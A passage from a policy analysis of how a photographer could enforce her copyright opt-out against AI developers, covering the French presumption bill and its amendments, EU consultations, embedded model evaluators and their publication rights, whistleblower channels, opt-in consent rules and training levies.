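Éric Bothorel, a deputy from the president's party, proposed several ways to narrow the bill. *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee rejected it, which was sensible because a provider can fill in the European template correctly without telling the photographer anything about her pictures. *Amendement N°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026), which the committee also rejected, would have required her to show, among other things, that her work resembled the provider's declared or identifiable training data, but most providers declare too little for her to show this.

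A third proposal, *Amendement N° AC8* (Bothorel), would limit the presumption to works whose owners had opted out. This fits the photographer's case and EU law quite well, since developers may mine lawfully accessible works whose owners have not opted out. The limit would also exclude many claims that could not succeed.

### Delays in Paris and Brussels

The French Senate approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly has not voted on it. In June, more than 100 amendments threatened to prevent the first debate. Adami's *IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?* (2026) accused the president's party of obstruction. Adami collects royalties for performers, who would benefit from the law. In November, the digital industry warned that some AI models might leave France but did not name any, according to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA* (2026). Journal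 du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that the Assembly put the bill on its agenda again for 19 November but ran out of time.

The European Commission has avoided taking a position on a presumption. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* responds to the paragraph that asks for a presumption but never mentions the presumption. The Commission promises to explore "complementary mechanisms" that would help rightholders obtain information, and to investigate ways of strengthening their position in enforcement. It also says that a study on a fingerprint-based registry of opt-outs is nearly finished.

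From 29 September to 3 November 2026, the Commission consulted rightholders, AI providers and others on possible changes to copyright law (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Its *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has a separate part on licensing and enforcement for generative AI, so a presumption remains possible. Any proposal should come during 2027, according to the Greek copyright office (OPI, *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*). The 2019 directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. If a new directive took as long, the photographer could rely on a European presumption from about 2032.

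A presumption would not necessarily have helped Like Company against Google. The French rule would still require an indication that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and Szpunar found none. The Parliament's version might have helped, because it depends on gaps in the provider's disclosures rather than on evidence about a particular work.

### Sending inspectors into the company

An inspector could look at the training data that the photographer cannot see. The AI Office can evaluate models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people shortly before that power took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took four people two months, and the whole unit did nothing else, it could complete 54 a year. The AI Accountability Lab counted 126 models that have or should have a training-data summary. The Office will probably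 concentrate on the most capable models, so it may never evaluate a small image company's model.

Some developers have therefore given outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced similar but narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

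In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a related voluntary accord with the White House. Under it, they have to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

California relies more on the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53. Ziosi et al. recommend that the state strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks must be.

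An inspector who cannot publish may still help an authority, but not the public. The arrangements differ considerably on this point:

| Arrangement | Who examines the company | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office evaluation | its staff or experts it appoints | the Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| METR at Anthropic | six METR employees | METR; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
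| OpenAI's embedded assessors | four outside organisations, each within an agreed scope | the assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| White House accord | auditors that the companies hire | not yet clear |
| SB 53 | state officials and outside readers of the published documents | the developer, which can redact trade secrets but must justify this and keep the full text for five years |

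METR published its first results at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also wrote that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. An embedded evaluator can therefore contradict its host in public, even if redactions prevent readers from fully checking its reasons.

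METR is less independent than bank examiners, who work for the state and can stay whether or not the bank wants them there. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and an evaluator that hopes to stay may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. Legislators could solve part of this problem by requiring such access by law and letting an authority choose the evaluators.

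Even then, these inspectors would do little to help the photographer. METR and the other evaluators study safety, the AI Office does not investigate individual works, and a random sample of the training images would almost certainly not include hers.

The European Parliament's resolution contains a better option for a photographer who wants to know whether a developer used her work. Developers would give their source documentation to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, which would tell rightholders whether their work was listed. If the documentation included image fingerprints, she could submit her photographs and learn whether each one was listed, while the developer's list stayed secret. The documentation might be incomplete, so someone would still have to inspect a sample of the developer's files.

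Employees can reveal what a developer does not disclose. Suppose an engineer in Paris knows that a colleague switched off the filter for images whose owners have opted out of AI training. She can report this through the AI Office's confidential channel as a possible breach of the duty to have a copyright policy, and EU law protects her against retaliation. That protection is less reliable if she goes to a newspaper first, unless there is an emergency or an authority has failed to act. SB 53 would not help a colleague in California, because it mainly protects staff who work on catastrophic risks.

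A tip like this could reveal more than a year of statistical tests would. But authorities cannot count on receiving one, and the engineer risks her career even if the law protects her. Whistleblower channels cost so little that legislators should create them anyway, along with whatever other measures they choose.

### Asking for permission first

Under an opt-in rule, a developer could train only on works whose owners had agreed. Maurel prefers this to the French presumption, which he calls a second-best solution, but he acknowledges that only the EU could introduce an opt-in rule.

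Requiring permission would make the photographer's case much simpler. She would not need a robots.txt file or proof that software could read her reservation on the day of the copying. Nor would it matter whether the developer took the picture from her site or from the blog, since she had not given permission to use either copy. But the developer's use of the picture would be just as hard to detect, so a company willing to ignore a refusal could also train without asking.

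An opt-in rule could also be expensive. In the central scenario of a Meta-financed brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga estimates that, compared with an opt-in rule, the EU's economy would gain €1.2 trillion by 2035 from unrestricted mining and €942 billion from the current opt-out. He expects opt-in to slow AI development substantially because a model needs so many works that their owners could block it by refusing or not answering.

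Biga has identified a real problem, because most owners of web pages would never reply to a request. The estimate is much less certain, because it depends on how far licences, older works in the public domain and synthetic data could replace the missing pages, and on whether European companies would train elsewhere. Meta also has an obvious interest in a high figure.

Hutiri and colleagues propose checking for consent at a different moment, when a user sends a request to a generator and before the model answers. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music catalogue and film studios. If a user asked for a picture in a certain artist's style, software would look up whether the artist allows this and on what conditions. It would refuse the request if the artist had not given permission.

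The photographer could test such a system herself by entering her own name. Her right would then apply at a point where outsiders can observe whether the company respects it, as with privacy signals. But a user who describes the harbour and the lamp post without naming her might still be able to generate the picture. The test also would not show her whether the developer had trained on her work. Copyright generally does not protect a style.

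### Paying without proof of use

A levy would avoid the need to find out who used which work. Germany introduced one in 1965, after people started copying music at home with tape recorders. The music rights society GEMA had wanted shops to record the identity of everyone who bought a recorder, but the Federal Court of Justice refused because checking what people did in their homes would have violated their privacy. The legislature then charged recorder manufacturers and distributed the money to rightholders.

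AI developers could pay in a similar way. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment linked to model training, after the French developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier that year. The think tank argues that individual licences can never cover most of the training data, and that existing deals are mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. Creative Commons would rather put levy money into a fund for open information, without giving individual authors a right to payment.

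The authority would only have to know a company's revenue, which auditors already check. But a levy shared among the owners of every work would pay very little for each one. Suppose AI companies earn €20 billion a year in Europe and pay 2% of it, or €400 million. If a tenth of this went to the owners of 5.85 billion images, they would receive about 0.7 cents per image, and a photographer with 2,000 pictures would get less than €14 a year. A fund could pay more for works that developers use more often, but it would then need the usage data that the levy was supposed to make unnecessary.

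The Parliament opposes a flat-rate payment in exchange for a global licence, and insists that rightholders remain free to refuse. It prefers voluntary collective licences for each sector, which a collecting society could negotiate on behalf of thousands of photographers. This would give photographers more bargaining power and spare developers thousands of separate contracts. But a developer has less reason to sign if it can use the pictures for free without anyone noticing.

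The photographer in Lyon asked developers not to use her pictures, and a €14 payment does not meet that request. If the law lets her keep the right to refuse alongside a levy, someone still has to check whether developers respect it.
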